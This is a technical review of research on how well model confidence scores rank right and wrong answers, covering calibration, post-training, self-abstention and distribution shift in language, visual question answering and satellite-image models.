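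Across the 14 models, AUROC rose strongly with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), while calibration error had no detectable relation to it. Plaut and colleagues expect more capable models to rank their answers better without becoming better calibrated. That seems plausible as a trend, but accuracy doesn't fully determine AUROC. Llama 3 8B got fewer questions right than Mixtral 8x7B (59% versus 69%) but had a higher AUROC (0.71 versus 0.62). AUROC also varies with the questions. The models were about equally accurate on two sets of commonsense questions, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, but their average AUROC was 0.68 on HellaSwag and 0.58 on WinoGrande.

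Plaut and colleagues set each model's confidence threshold with only 20 labelled questions. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer, and scaled the totals so that a perfect score was 100. Abstaining when confidence was low raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 2 to 27, Llama 3 70B's from 35 to 47 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60 to 65. Gains among the weakest models mean less. Falcon 7B, for example, rose from −113 to −3, but it would have scored 0 by never answering.

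### What post-training changes

Companies turn a base model into a chat model through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example replies. Preference optimisation then makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own replies, for instance when they answer a maths problem correctly.

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that its calibration looked very poor. Dividing all its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. With two possible answers, this division lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76. Post-training had apparently exaggerated the gaps between logits by a fairly consistent factor.

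In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the change stage by stage through the public intermediate versions of Tülu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions and measured its confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The first two columns of figures below show their results as shares of all questions. The coverage and risk at a threshold of 0.95 are calculated from those two columns.

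| Stage | Right, at 0.95 or above | Wrong, at 0.95 or above | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 6.8% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 14.4% | 8% |
| After preference optimisation | 21.29% | 2.79% | 24.1% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 28.5% | 13% |

Confident mistakes became about 14 times as common. (In one case that human checkers confirmed, a model from the wider set in the study answered that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.) Confident right answers also became almost four times as common, so the threshold of 0.95 now lets through far more answers of both kinds. Risk normally rises somewhat when a system answers more questions, because the extra ones tend to be harder. Counts at a single threshold can't show whether the ranking itself became worse, because that requires comparing the stages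 at equal coverage. They do show that a threshold chosen for one version of a model shouldn't be carried over to the next.

Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their released chat versions, which made 10 to 35 times as many confident mistakes. These figures are harder to interpret because the paper's tables give inconsistent accuracy results. In one table, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training, but in another it rises on both sets of questions.

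Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones in four open models, before and after preference optimisation. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. After temperature scaling, the AUROCs from before and after preference optimisation differed by no more than 0.016. Preference optimisation seems to have inflated these models' confidence without much changing how it ranked their answers. This is more encouraging than the counts of confident mistakes suggest, though Moon tested single-letter answers and Huang and colleagues studied written ones.

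Like any training for accuracy alone, reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers gives a model no incentive to keep its confidence accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse rewards that do, for models that state a confidence $c$ along with each answer. One scheme pays $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

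$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2.$$

This expected reward is highest at $c=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and an answer that is more likely to be right has a higher expected reward. Without the 1 in the reward for a right answer, the best expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$. The model could then reach the maximum of 0 either with an answer that is certain to be right or with a deliberately wrong answer and a stated confidence of 0.

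### Confidence during long reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before the final answer. These steps usually state the answer already, so the probability of the final tokens may measure little more than whether the model copies its own conclusion. Confidence has to be measured elsewhere in the text, and the best place seems to depend on how the model was trained.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. The first was trained to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The second was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether its final answers were right. The third was trained by distillation, in which it generated its own solutions and the larger model supplied target probabilities for every token. They measured confidence as the average negative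 log probability of the few most likely next tokens. This average is high when one token has nearly all the probability and the others have almost none, so it measures how concentrated the distribution is rather than the probability of an answer.

Li and colleagues first measured each model's confidence before it did any reasoning, and checked how well this predicted whether a majority vote over many attempts would solve the problem. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the AUROC was 0.61 for the original model, 0.58 after imitation, 0.73 after distillation and 0.26 after reinforcement learning. A value of 0.26 means confidence was usually higher on the problems the model went on to fail, so abstaining when confidence was low would have done harm.

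After the reasoning, the order was nearly reversed. Li and colleagues kept only the 10% most confident attempts at each problem and took a vote among their answers. On average across four sets of maths problems, this raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the reinforcement-learning version, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the imitation version and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled version. In the later part of the distilled version's text, the model's confidence had become higher in wrong attempts than in right ones.

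The voting test compares attempts at the same problem, but abstention requires comparing different problems, so doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. The study also covers only one small model on maths. Still, it is a reason to recheck any confidence score after a change in training, even when the questions stay the same.

### When models abstain by themselves

In the examples so far, software outside the model applied the threshold. A chat model can also decline to answer on its own, and Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when their confidence is low in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, the models had to answer, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. After the researchers divided its logits by 4.1, its confidence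 separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

In the second phase, the same questions came with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily relevant information could be retrieved. An increase of 0.1 in confidence made abstention about 12 percentage points less likely, and GPT-4o abstained half the time at a confidence of about 0.77.

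GPT-4o's confidence is related to whether it chooses to answer, but only loosely. Confidence alone predicted that choice with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and accuracy on the 434 questions it chose to answer rose only to 69.1%. An outside threshold that selected the 434 questions with the highest confidence would have raised accuracy to at least 81%, given the AUROC of 0.90. (With 637 right answers and 363 wrong ones, having more than 81 wrong answers in the top 434 would pull the AUROC below 0.90.)

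The third phase was meant to show that confidence causally affects abstention. Kumaran and colleagues measured the difference between the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, on 25 questions where the best answer was far more probable than the abstain option and on 25 where the gap was small. They then added this difference to the activations on new questions, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 28% of questions without intervention, 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence and 67% with the strongest push towards low confidence. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift of probability between the abstain option and the real answers.

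This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, so moving probability away from the abstain option reduces abstention almost by definition. The intervention also did little to improve which questions the model chose to answer. Accuracy on answered questions rose only from 54% to 59% when the share of questions answered fell from 93% to a third. The model's abstentions clearly depend on something inside it that can be raised or lowered, but the experiment doesn't show that this is a good estimate of its chance of being right.

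In the last phase, the prompt gave a confidence threshold below which the model should abstain. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen models, though Gemma rarely abstained until they changed the prompt. They left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

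Moon found even less response to stated thresholds in 12 versions of small open models. Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than the model's confidence. It is better to control coverage by applying the threshold outside the model, where raising it can never cause the system to answer more questions.

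## One model on familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial visual questions

Khan and Fu tested their main model, BLIP, on about 40,000 questions from VQAv2, 5,000 from OK-VQA and 10,000 from AdVQA. BLIP has about 200 million parameters, and its developers had already tuned it on VQAv2. All three sets use the same kind of everyday photograph, so they differ mostly in what people asked. OK-VQA questions need outside knowledge, and AdVQA questions had already fooled a strong model.

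BLIP's confidence was the highest score it gave to any answer on a dataset's fixed list. On VQAv2, Khan and Fu describe a bimodal histogram with right and wrong answers clearly separated. On OK-VQA, many right answers had low confidence, and on AdVQA, many wrong answers had high confidence. They conclude that abstaining on confidence alone works on VQAv2 but fails on the other two. A histogram can be bimodal without separating right answers from wrong ones, but the paper's appendix has enough numbers to measure the separation.

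### Accuracy from the most confident answers down

The appendix gives BLIP's accuracy at ten percentiles of confidence. Each figure covers every answer at or above that percentile, not just those near it. This isn't in the captions, but the paper's coverage tables confirm it. For example, accuracy at the tenth percentile on VQAv2 is 89.8%, and a separate table lists 90% coverage at 10% risk. On AdVQA, accuracy at the fiftieth percentile is 60.1%, and coverage at 40% risk is 51%.

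When BLIP answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, its accuracy rises from 83.7% to 99.4% on VQAv2, from 47.7% to 64.7% on OK-VQA and from 43.0% to 60.1% on AdVQA. The gains are all 16 or 17 percentage points, but the largest possible gain differs between datasets. If every right answer had ranked above every wrong one, accuracy would have reached 100% on VQAv2, 95% on OK-VQA and 86% on AdVQA. Ranking by confidence therefore gave 96% of the possible gain on VQAv2, 36% on OK-VQA and 40% on AdVQA.

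Subtraction gives the accuracy within each tenth of the answers. If $A_k$ is the accuracy of the $k$ most confident tenths together, the accuracy of tenth $k$ alone is

$$a_k = kA_k - (k-1)A_{k-1}.$$

For instance, out of 100 typical AdVQA answers, 43.0 are right. The 90 most confident are 47.2% accurate, so they include 42.5 of the right answers. That leaves about 0.5 right answers among the ten least confident, or 5%. The rest of this table comes from the same subtraction, and rounding in the published figures could shift the lower rows by about a percentage point.

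| Answers ranked by confidence | VQAv2, right | OK-VQA, right | AdVQA, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident tenth | 100% | 91% | 69% |
| 2nd | 100% | 75% | 62% |
| 3rd | 100% | 64% | 60% |
| 4th | 100% | 50% | 56% |
| 5th | 98% | 44% | 53% |
| 6th | 93% | 39% | 48% |
| 7th | 87% | 39% | 35% |
| 8th | 73% | 31% | 25% |
| 9th | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Least confident tenth | 29% | 21% | 5% |
| All answers | 83.7% | 47.7% | 43.0% |

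Accuracy falls steadily from the most confident answers to the least confident on all three datasets. Confidence still helps separate right answers from wrong ones on OK-VQA and AdVQA, so "fails" is too strong if it means that the ranking is useless.

### Estimating the AUROC

Khan and Fu don't report an AUROC for BLIP's confidence, but it's possible to estimate one from the tenths. Let $r_i$ be the share of right answers in tenth $i$ and $w_i = 1 - r_i$ the share of wrong ones, with tenth 1 the most confident. A right answer beats every wrong answer in a lower tenth. Within the same tenth the order is unknown, so each pair counts as a tie, worth half a win:

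$$\text{AUROC} \approx \frac{\sum_i r_i\left(\tfrac{1}{2}w_i + \sum_{j>i} w_j\right)}{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)\left(\sum_i w_i\right)}.$$

This comes to about 0.91 for VQAv2, 0.74 for OK-VQA and 0.73 for AdVQA.

The ties don't affect the conclusion. The VQAv2 estimate would fall only to 0.88 if every right answer ranked below every wrong one within its tenth, and the other two would rise only to 0.78 and 0.77 if the order were reversed. The calculation also counts each answer as simply right or wrong, although scoring in visual question answering can give partial credit. That makes the second decimal place doubtful, but it's unlikely to explain a gap this large.

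### Similar AUROCs, different mistakes

OK-VQA and AdVQA have almost the same AUROC, but a user would notice a big difference between them. On OK-VQA, high confidence is fairly good evidence that an answer is right, since 91% of the most confident tenth of answers are right. But low confidence is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because about a fifth of the least confident tenth are right. AdVQA has the opposite pattern, since almost all of the least confident tenth are wrong, but so are nearly a third of the most confident tenth.

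Someone who wants a low error rate cares mostly about BLIP's most confident answers, which are much less accurate on AdVQA than on OK-VQA. At 20% risk, BLIP could answer 25% of OK-VQA questions but only 1% of AdVQA questions. At 30% risk, the figures are 40% and 9%. At 40% risk they are closer, at 61% and 51%. BLIP's slightly lower base accuracy on AdVQA explains little of this difference, because the gap is largest among its most confident answers.

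Khan and Fu found much the same with ALBEF, an older model of similar size. At 20% risk, it could answer 21% of OK-VQA questions and almost no AdVQA questions. At 30% risk, it could answer 41% and 7%. Their VQAv2 coverage tables for BLIP and ALBEF are identical to the last digit, which is almost certainly a mistake. We therefore can't tell how much less useful ALBEF's confidence was on OK-VQA and AdVQA than on familiar questions.

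### Why one threshold doesn't work for all three

A user has to choose a threshold before knowing what kind of question will come next, so the values of the scores matter as well as their order. Khan and Fu attribute BLIP's low raw scores, all below about 0.07, to the model having to assign a score to any possible sentence. That can't be the full explanation, because a model can spread a little probability over countless other sentences and still give "yes" a probability of 0.99.

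BLIP's average raw score is 0.042 on VQAv2, 0.020 on OK-VQA and 0.032 on AdVQA. Compared with VQAv2, the score falls by about half on OK-VQA, where accuracy falls by 43%, but by only a quarter on AdVQA, where accuracy falls by 49%. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs*, confidence should drop when the evidence gets worse, as when a video has fewer frames. The photographs in AdVQA are no worse than those in VQAv2, but a similar requirement makes sense for harder questions, and BLIP's scores don't meet it.

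Subtraction also gives the average score in each tenth, though less precisely, because the paper rounds the scores to three decimals. The results agree with the histograms that Khan and Fu describe:

- On OK-VQA, the five least confident tenths all average below 0.013, and they contain about a third of the right answers. On VQAv2, at most two tenths average that low, with about a tenth of the right answers.
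- On AdVQA, the three most confident tenths average about 0.05 or more, and they contain about a fifth of the wrong answers. The corresponding share is about 2% on OK-VQA and at most 6% on VQAv2.

Suppose a user tunes the threshold on VQAv2 to a raw score of about 0.042. BLIP then answers roughly 60% of VQAv2 questions, and about 98% of those answers are right. With the same threshold, it would answer about 15% of OK-VQA questions, with an accuracy between 83% and 91%. It would also answer about a third of AdVQA questions, but only about 63% of those answers would be right, a risk of about 37% instead of the 2% the user expected.

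Answers with the same average score can differ in accuracy across datasets. The highest-scoring 70% of VQAv2 answers, 10% of OK-VQA answers and 30% of AdVQA answers all have an average raw score of about 0.055, but their accuracies are 97%, 91% and 64%, respectively. A higher threshold wouldn't fix this, because even the highest-scoring 10% of AdVQA answers, which average 0.062, are only 69% accurate.

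### Is BLIP overconfident on adversarial questions?

Khan and Fu rescaled BLIP's scores by searching for the multiplier that best matched confidence to accuracy on the test questions themselves. They report that BLIP was systematically overconfident on AdVQA but not on OK-VQA. On AdVQA, its rescaled confidence averaged 0.64 and its accuracy was 43%. For the most confident half of its answers, confidence averaged 0.96 and accuracy was 60%. On OK-VQA, confidence averaged 0.39 and accuracy was 48%, so BLIP was underconfident overall, though it was overconfident on the most confident tenth of its answers.

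The captions give multipliers of 19.3 for VQAv2, 19.9 for OK-VQA and 12.5 for AdVQA. However, the rescaled AdVQA scores in the table are about 19.9 times the raw ones, not 12.5 times. With 12.5, most of the overconfidence disappears:

| AdVQA answers | Accuracy | Confidence as printed | Raw score × 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Most confident half | 60% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Most confident tenth | 69% | 1.00 | 0.78 |

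BLIP is overconfident on AdVQA when its scores are scaled by a multiplier that suits the other two datasets. That is still the result that matters in practice, because a user would choose the multiplier on familiar questions and wouldn't have labelled adversarial ones to find a better one. But even the better multiplier would leave the AUROC at about 0.73. Khan and Fu likewise take their OK-VQA result as a sign that calibration isn't the only problem.

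### How much of the drop comes from harder questions?

The tenths also give a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from BLIP's lower base accuracy on OK-VQA and AdVQA. If BLIP's right and wrong answers kept the confidences they have on VQAv2, but only 47.7% of the answers were right, as on OK-VQA, the most confident half would be about 80% right. With AdVQA's base accuracy of 43.0%, it would be about 74% right.

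| Accuracy of the most confident half | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP on VQAv2 | 99% | 99% |
| Same separation, but this dataset's base accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| BLIP on this dataset | 65% | 60% |

By this estimate, more than half of the drop comes from lower base accuracy and the remaining 14 or 15 points from weaker separation. Khan and Fu's plot of risk against coverage combines the two effects, so the signal looks worse than it is.

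The VQAv2 result may also be inflated. BLIP was 83.7% accurate on Khan and Fu's questions, but the paper that introduced the model, *BLIP* (2022), reported about 78% on the official test set. Khan and Fu used a selected subset of the validation questions, which may have been easier. The tuning data may also have overlapped with the validation questions, which would have made BLIP unusually accurate and confident on those it had already seen. Either problem would exaggerate the contrast with OK-VQA and AdVQA, but wouldn't affect the results on those two datasets.

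### Other models on familiar questions

Results for other models are another reason to suspect that BLIP's VQAv2 figures are too favorable. At 1% risk, BLIP could answer 55% of the VQAv2 questions. Whitehead and colleagues tested four earlier models, with accuracies between 65% and 70%, and none could answer more than 7.5% at that risk using top-answer confidence. If the models had abstained only on their wrong answers, they could have answered 60% to 66%.

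Top-answer confidence was much more useful at looser risk limits. The four models could answer 40% to 54% of the questions at 10% risk, and 69% to 82% at 20%. So whether confidence works on familiar questions depends on how many errors the user will accept. At 1% risk, a few confident mistakes are enough to make a model withhold most of its right answers. Wrong labels could cause the same problem, so Whitehead and colleagues checked the supposed mistakes by hand under a scoring rule that heavily penalised errors. Most were real mistakes, and removing the rest didn't change the ranking of the models or abstention methods.

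A more accurate model didn't always have better confidence scores. CLIP-ViL was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ViLBERT, but at 1% risk it could answer slightly fewer questions (6.8% versus 7.5%). The paper's trained selector raised that share to 15.7% for CLIP-ViL. Thresholds chosen on one set of VQAv2 questions worked reasonably well on another, as expected when both sets come from the same source.

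### Adding a few adversarial questions

Real users are likely to ask both familiar and adversarial questions, so Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, mixed VQAv2 and AdVQA questions in different proportions. They tested two versions of OFA-Large, a 470-million-parameter model with about 78% accuracy on VQAv2, trained on different amounts of data. At 1% risk, the version with less training data could answer 20.6% of VQAv2 questions using top-answer confidence, but only 4.8% of questions in a mixture that was one-tenth AdVQA. The version with more training data was slightly more accurate, but its coverage was lower in both cases, falling from 16.3% to 1.3%.

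Coverage dropped this much because confident mistakes on AdVQA questions forced the threshold up, which also excluded many right answers to familiar questions. If the first version had abstained on all the AdVQA questions, it could still have answered 20.6% of the remaining nine-tenths, or 18.5% of the whole mixture. The effect was weaker when more errors were acceptable. At 10% risk, the first version's coverage fell from 75% to 66%, about the same as if it had abstained on every AdVQA question.

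These coverage figures are optimistic in one respect, because they use the best threshold for the mixture, which can't be found without knowing which answers are right. Dancette and colleagues also tested thresholds chosen only on VQAv2. They gave up to 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −100 for a completely wrong answer, then averaged the points over all questions and multiplied by 100. The first version's score fell from 8.2 on VQAv2 to 0.2 on the mixture, and the second version's fell from 6.3 to −2.5. Adversarial questions made up a tenth of the mixture, and the second version scored lower on it than a model that never answered, which would have scored 0.

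*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with BEiT-3 large, which was 78.6% accurate on VQAv2. The table below gives the model's coverage at 1% risk when trained in the usual way. The last column gives the calculated coverage for a system that would recognise every AdVQA question and abstain on it.

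| Share of AdVQA questions | Coverage with top-answer confidence | Coverage if it abstained on all AdVQA questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.2% | 32% |
| 10% | 25.4% | 29% |
| 33% | 11.0% | 22% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 16% |
| 67% | 2.6% | 11% |

BEiT-3 did much better than OFA-Large on the mixture with 10% AdVQA, so not every model has the sharp fall seen with OFA-Large. But when a third of the questions were adversarial, BEiT-3's coverage was only half what it would have been if the system had abstained on every adversarial question.

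Coverage also depended on the type of question. On VQAv2 alone, BEiT-3 could answer 56% of yes-or-no questions at 1% overall risk, but only 6.5% of questions whose answer is a number and 20% of the rest. When a third of the questions were adversarial, it could answer 27% of yes-or-no questions, no number questions and 4% of the rest. AdVQA has more number questions and fewer yes-or-no questions than VQAv2, so part of the fall in coverage comes from the change in question types.

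Wieczorek and colleagues noticed that confidence could become less reliable during tuning before accuracy fell. Coverage at very low risk declined first, then coverage at higher risk, and finally accuracy. The most accurate version of a model may therefore be one whose most confident answers have already become less reliable. They also trained BEiT-3 to learn a range of plausible weights, then lowered its confidence when versions sampled from that range disagreed. This raised coverage at 1% risk in both tests, but coverage still fell from 37.3% on VQAv2 to 6.5% when two-thirds of the questions came from AdVQA.

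### Newer models that reason about pictures

BLIP, OFA and BEiT-3 choose from a list of short answers. Newer vision-language models often write out their reasoning first, and researchers have tested their confidence on AdVQA less. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested Pixel-Reasoner, an open model that can zoom in on part of a picture before answering. With zooming, it got 58.1% of AdVQA questions right, but abstaining based on token probabilities gave essentially zero coverage even at 30% risk. The average risk over all coverage levels was 40.3%, only slightly better than the 41.9% for a random ranking.

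It did somewhat better on V\* Bench, a set of questions about small details in high-resolution pictures, with an average risk of 15.7%, against 19.5% for a random ranking. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used the log probability of the whole final message as the score. That message includes the last step of reasoning as well as the answer, so the score wasn't quite top-answer confidence, as BLIP's was, and unusual wording could lower the score of a right answer. They also tried scoring other parts of the conversation, but the final message generally worked best. Reasoning may also make the signal itself less reliable, since *The Cost of Reasoning* reports that writing out reasoning makes vision-language models overconfident.

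Commercial models have become much more accurate on AdVQA. With zooming, OpenAI's o3 got 72% of the questions right and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 81%, compared with 43% for BLIP in Khan and Fu's experiment. Rodriguez and Rohrbach couldn't test whether token probabilities had also become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because they didn't have access to either model's log probabilities.

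## Three different ways the signal fails out of distribution

The claim that top-answer confidence fails on unfamiliar questions can mean three things:

- Base accuracy falls. The model makes more mistakes, so more of them get past the threshold, even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.
- The ranking weakens. Right answers no longer tend to have much higher confidence than wrong ones.
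- The scores shift. Higher confidence still means a better answer, but a score of 0.8 no longer means what it did on familiar questions.

The table shows how each of these affects the usual measures if nothing else changes.

| Measured on the unfamiliar questions alone | Base accuracy falls | Ranking weakens | Scores shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | falls | same | same |
| AUROC | same | falls | same |
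| Risk-coverage curve | worse | worse | same |
| Risk at the old threshold | rises | usually rises | rises or falls |

A worse risk-coverage curve could therefore come from lower base accuracy or a weaker ranking, and AUROC helps tell them apart. A shift in the scores changes neither measure, because both use the scores only to rank the answers. Finding a shift requires comparing accuracy at the same score on familiar and unfamiliar questions, or applying the old threshold to the unfamiliar ones. Real experiments usually show a mix of these problems, as BLIP's results on OK-VQA and AdVQA did.

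### More mistakes to catch

Let $a$ be the base accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that pass the threshold, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass. Out of all the questions, a fraction $at$ get a right answer that passes and $(1-a)f$ get a wrong answer that passes. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{accuracy among answered questions} = \frac{at}{at+(1-a)f}.$$

Suppose 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones pass the confidence threshold. With a base accuracy of 0.84, 100 questions produce 84 right answers, of which 42 pass, and 16 wrong ones, of which 1.6 pass. The system is then right on 96% of the questions it answers. With a base accuracy of 0.45, 22.5 right answers and 5.5 wrong ones pass, so accuracy is only 80%. Risk rises from 4% to 20%, although the threshold passes the same percentages of right and wrong answers as before.

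The odds form of the rule makes the cause easier to see:

$$\frac{\text{right answers that pass}}{\text{wrong answers that pass}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

The filter multiplies the odds by $t/f$, which is 5 in both cases, but the starting odds are 5.25 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. To reach 96% accuracy in the second case, the filter would have to multiply the odds by 32. If half of the right answers still passed, only 1.6% of the wrong ones could pass.

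AUROC stays the same here. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) describes this as invariance to base rates. A user who sees only the AUROC therefore won't learn that the risk is now five times as high.

The calculation assumes that confidence doesn't fall when questions get harder. If it does, coverage may fall instead of risk rising. The earlier model, for example, answered clear questions with a confidence of 0.98 and unclear ones with 0.55, and was calibrated on both. If the share of clear questions drops from half to a tenth, base accuracy falls from 76.5% to 59.3%. A threshold of 0.9 still gives 2% risk, but the system now answers 10% of the questions instead of 50%.

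A threshold chosen to limit average risk can fail when questions get harder, because answers with confidence just above the threshold are riskier than average, and a harder set of questions contains more of them. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set thresholds for three small language models to keep risk at or below 10% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They chose the thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. When half of the test questions were hard, risk went above 10% in 47% of random trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 9% to 11% of trials without the change in difficulty.

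Salem and colleagues sorted questions by the tested model's own confidence, which makes the result partly circular. When they used another model's confidence instead, risk still went over the limit in 31% to 39% of trials.

### A weaker ranking

The clearest recent example is *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift* (2026), in which Zheng, Li and colleagues studied models that find the names of people, organisations and places in text. They trained the models on about 1,000 sentences from filings with the US financial regulator, then tested them on other filings, financial news and tweets about general topics.

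One model used BERT, an early Google language model that doesn't generate text, to label each word in a sentence. The probability of its chosen labels separated right names from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.922 on filings, but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. Its calibration error was 0.10 on filings and 0.07 on both news and tweets, so someone who checked only calibration would have seen a slight improvement.

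The other main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, writes the names out in JSON, a data format full of brackets, quotation marks and field labels. Zheng and colleagues compared several confidence scores for it, including these three:

| AUROC for Qwen2.5-0.5B | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean probability, whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Geometric mean probability, tokens of the name only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
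| Share of five sampled outputs that contain the name | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The whole-output score was the best of the three on filings and the worst on news and tweets. Zheng and colleagues suggest the format tokens are the cause. Once the model has learned JSON, it gives the brackets and labels a probability near 1 whatever the text is about. Suppose an output has 30 tokens, of which three belong to the name and the rest have a probability of 1. If the name's tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the whole-output score is 0.99, and at 0.5 it is still 0.93. On tweets, the average whole-output score was above 0.9 even when the extracted names were wrong.

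This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Squeezing the scores together lowers the AUROC only if it changes their order, which happens only when outputs differ in length or when small changes in the other tokens outweigh the difference in the name. Ties may also matter, because all the names in a sentence share one whole-output score. The tweets had about two names per sentence and the filings had about one, so right and wrong names would have tied more often on tweets.

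Abstention worked very well on filings. Qwen made at least one mistake in 34.3% of sentences when it answered all of them, but in fewer than 2% when it answered only the 40% with the highest name-level confidence. On news, the share of sentences with a mistake fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25% when Qwen answered only a small fraction of them. On tweets, Qwen made a mistake in about 95% of sentences, and none of the scores could pick out a usefully large group with few mistakes.

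The failure on tweets seems to come more from low base accuracy than from poor ranking. The name-level AUROC was slightly higher on tweets than on news, and dropping the least confident 40% of names raised accuracy on names from 31% to 43%. But a sentence counts as right only if the model gets all its names right, and only about 5% of sentences did. A filter that passes 50% of right sentences and 10% of wrong ones would raise accuracy from 5% to only 21%.

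These models were very small and had little training data. A version with three times as many parameters showed a similar pattern and made mistakes in 86% of the tweets, but Zheng and colleagues trained it only once. In larger models, confidence may lose less of its ability to rank correct outputs above incorrect ones.

A change in the mix of questions can also lower AUROC, even if the model gets no worse at any kind of question. In the example with clear and unclear questions, reducing the share of clear ones from half to a tenth lowers AUROC from 0.80 to 0.58, because most pairs of a right and a wrong answer now come from two unclear questions with the same confidence. AUROC is unaffected by base accuracy only if the distributions of confidence for right answers and for wrong answers both stay the same. In this example they change, although the threshold of 0.9 works as well as before.

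### When abstaining stops helping

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) went further by degrading the inputs until almost nothing was left to rank. They took 16 image models, most already trained on satellite pictures or ordinary photographs, and fitted a simple classifier on top of each to label satellite and aerial pictures. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test pictures at five levels of severity.

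Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean pictures to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. The gain in accuracy from abstaining on the least confident 10% of pictures shrank towards zero as the damage increased. Abstaining slightly reduced accuracy for three models under heavy sensor noise, and for a baseline that used random, untrained image features under cloud.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention can't get around confident mistakes. However, much of the shrinkage in the accuracy gain from abstaining is arithmetic. Even if every discarded answer were wrong, dropping 10% of the answers would raise accuracy only from $a$ to $a/0.9$, a gain of 9 percentage points at 84% accuracy but less than 2 at 15%. A gain near zero on badly damaged pictures is therefore weak evidence about how well confidence ranks the answers. A negative gain is much stronger evidence, because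 it means the discarded answers were right more often than the ones the system kept.

The study's other measure, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, separates the two effects better. It is the actual area minus the area for a perfect ranking of the same answers. With base accuracy $a$, a random ranking has an area of $1-a$ and a perfect one has $1-a+a\ln a$, so the excess area for a random ranking is $-a\ln a$. Dividing the measured excess by this value gives a scale on which 0% is a perfect ranking and 100% is a random one.

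| Pictures | Average accuracy | Excess area | Excess for a random ranking | Measured as a share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Cloud, third level | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, fifth level | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

These shares are rough because they come from averages over many models and datasets. They suggest that confidence ranked answers less well as the cloud thickened, though it remained better than random on average. The raw excess hardly changed between the third and fifth levels, so it does not show most of the decline in ranking between them. Under sensor noise, the raw excess even improved at the higher levels, which Lehmann and colleagues attribute to accuracy falling close to chance.

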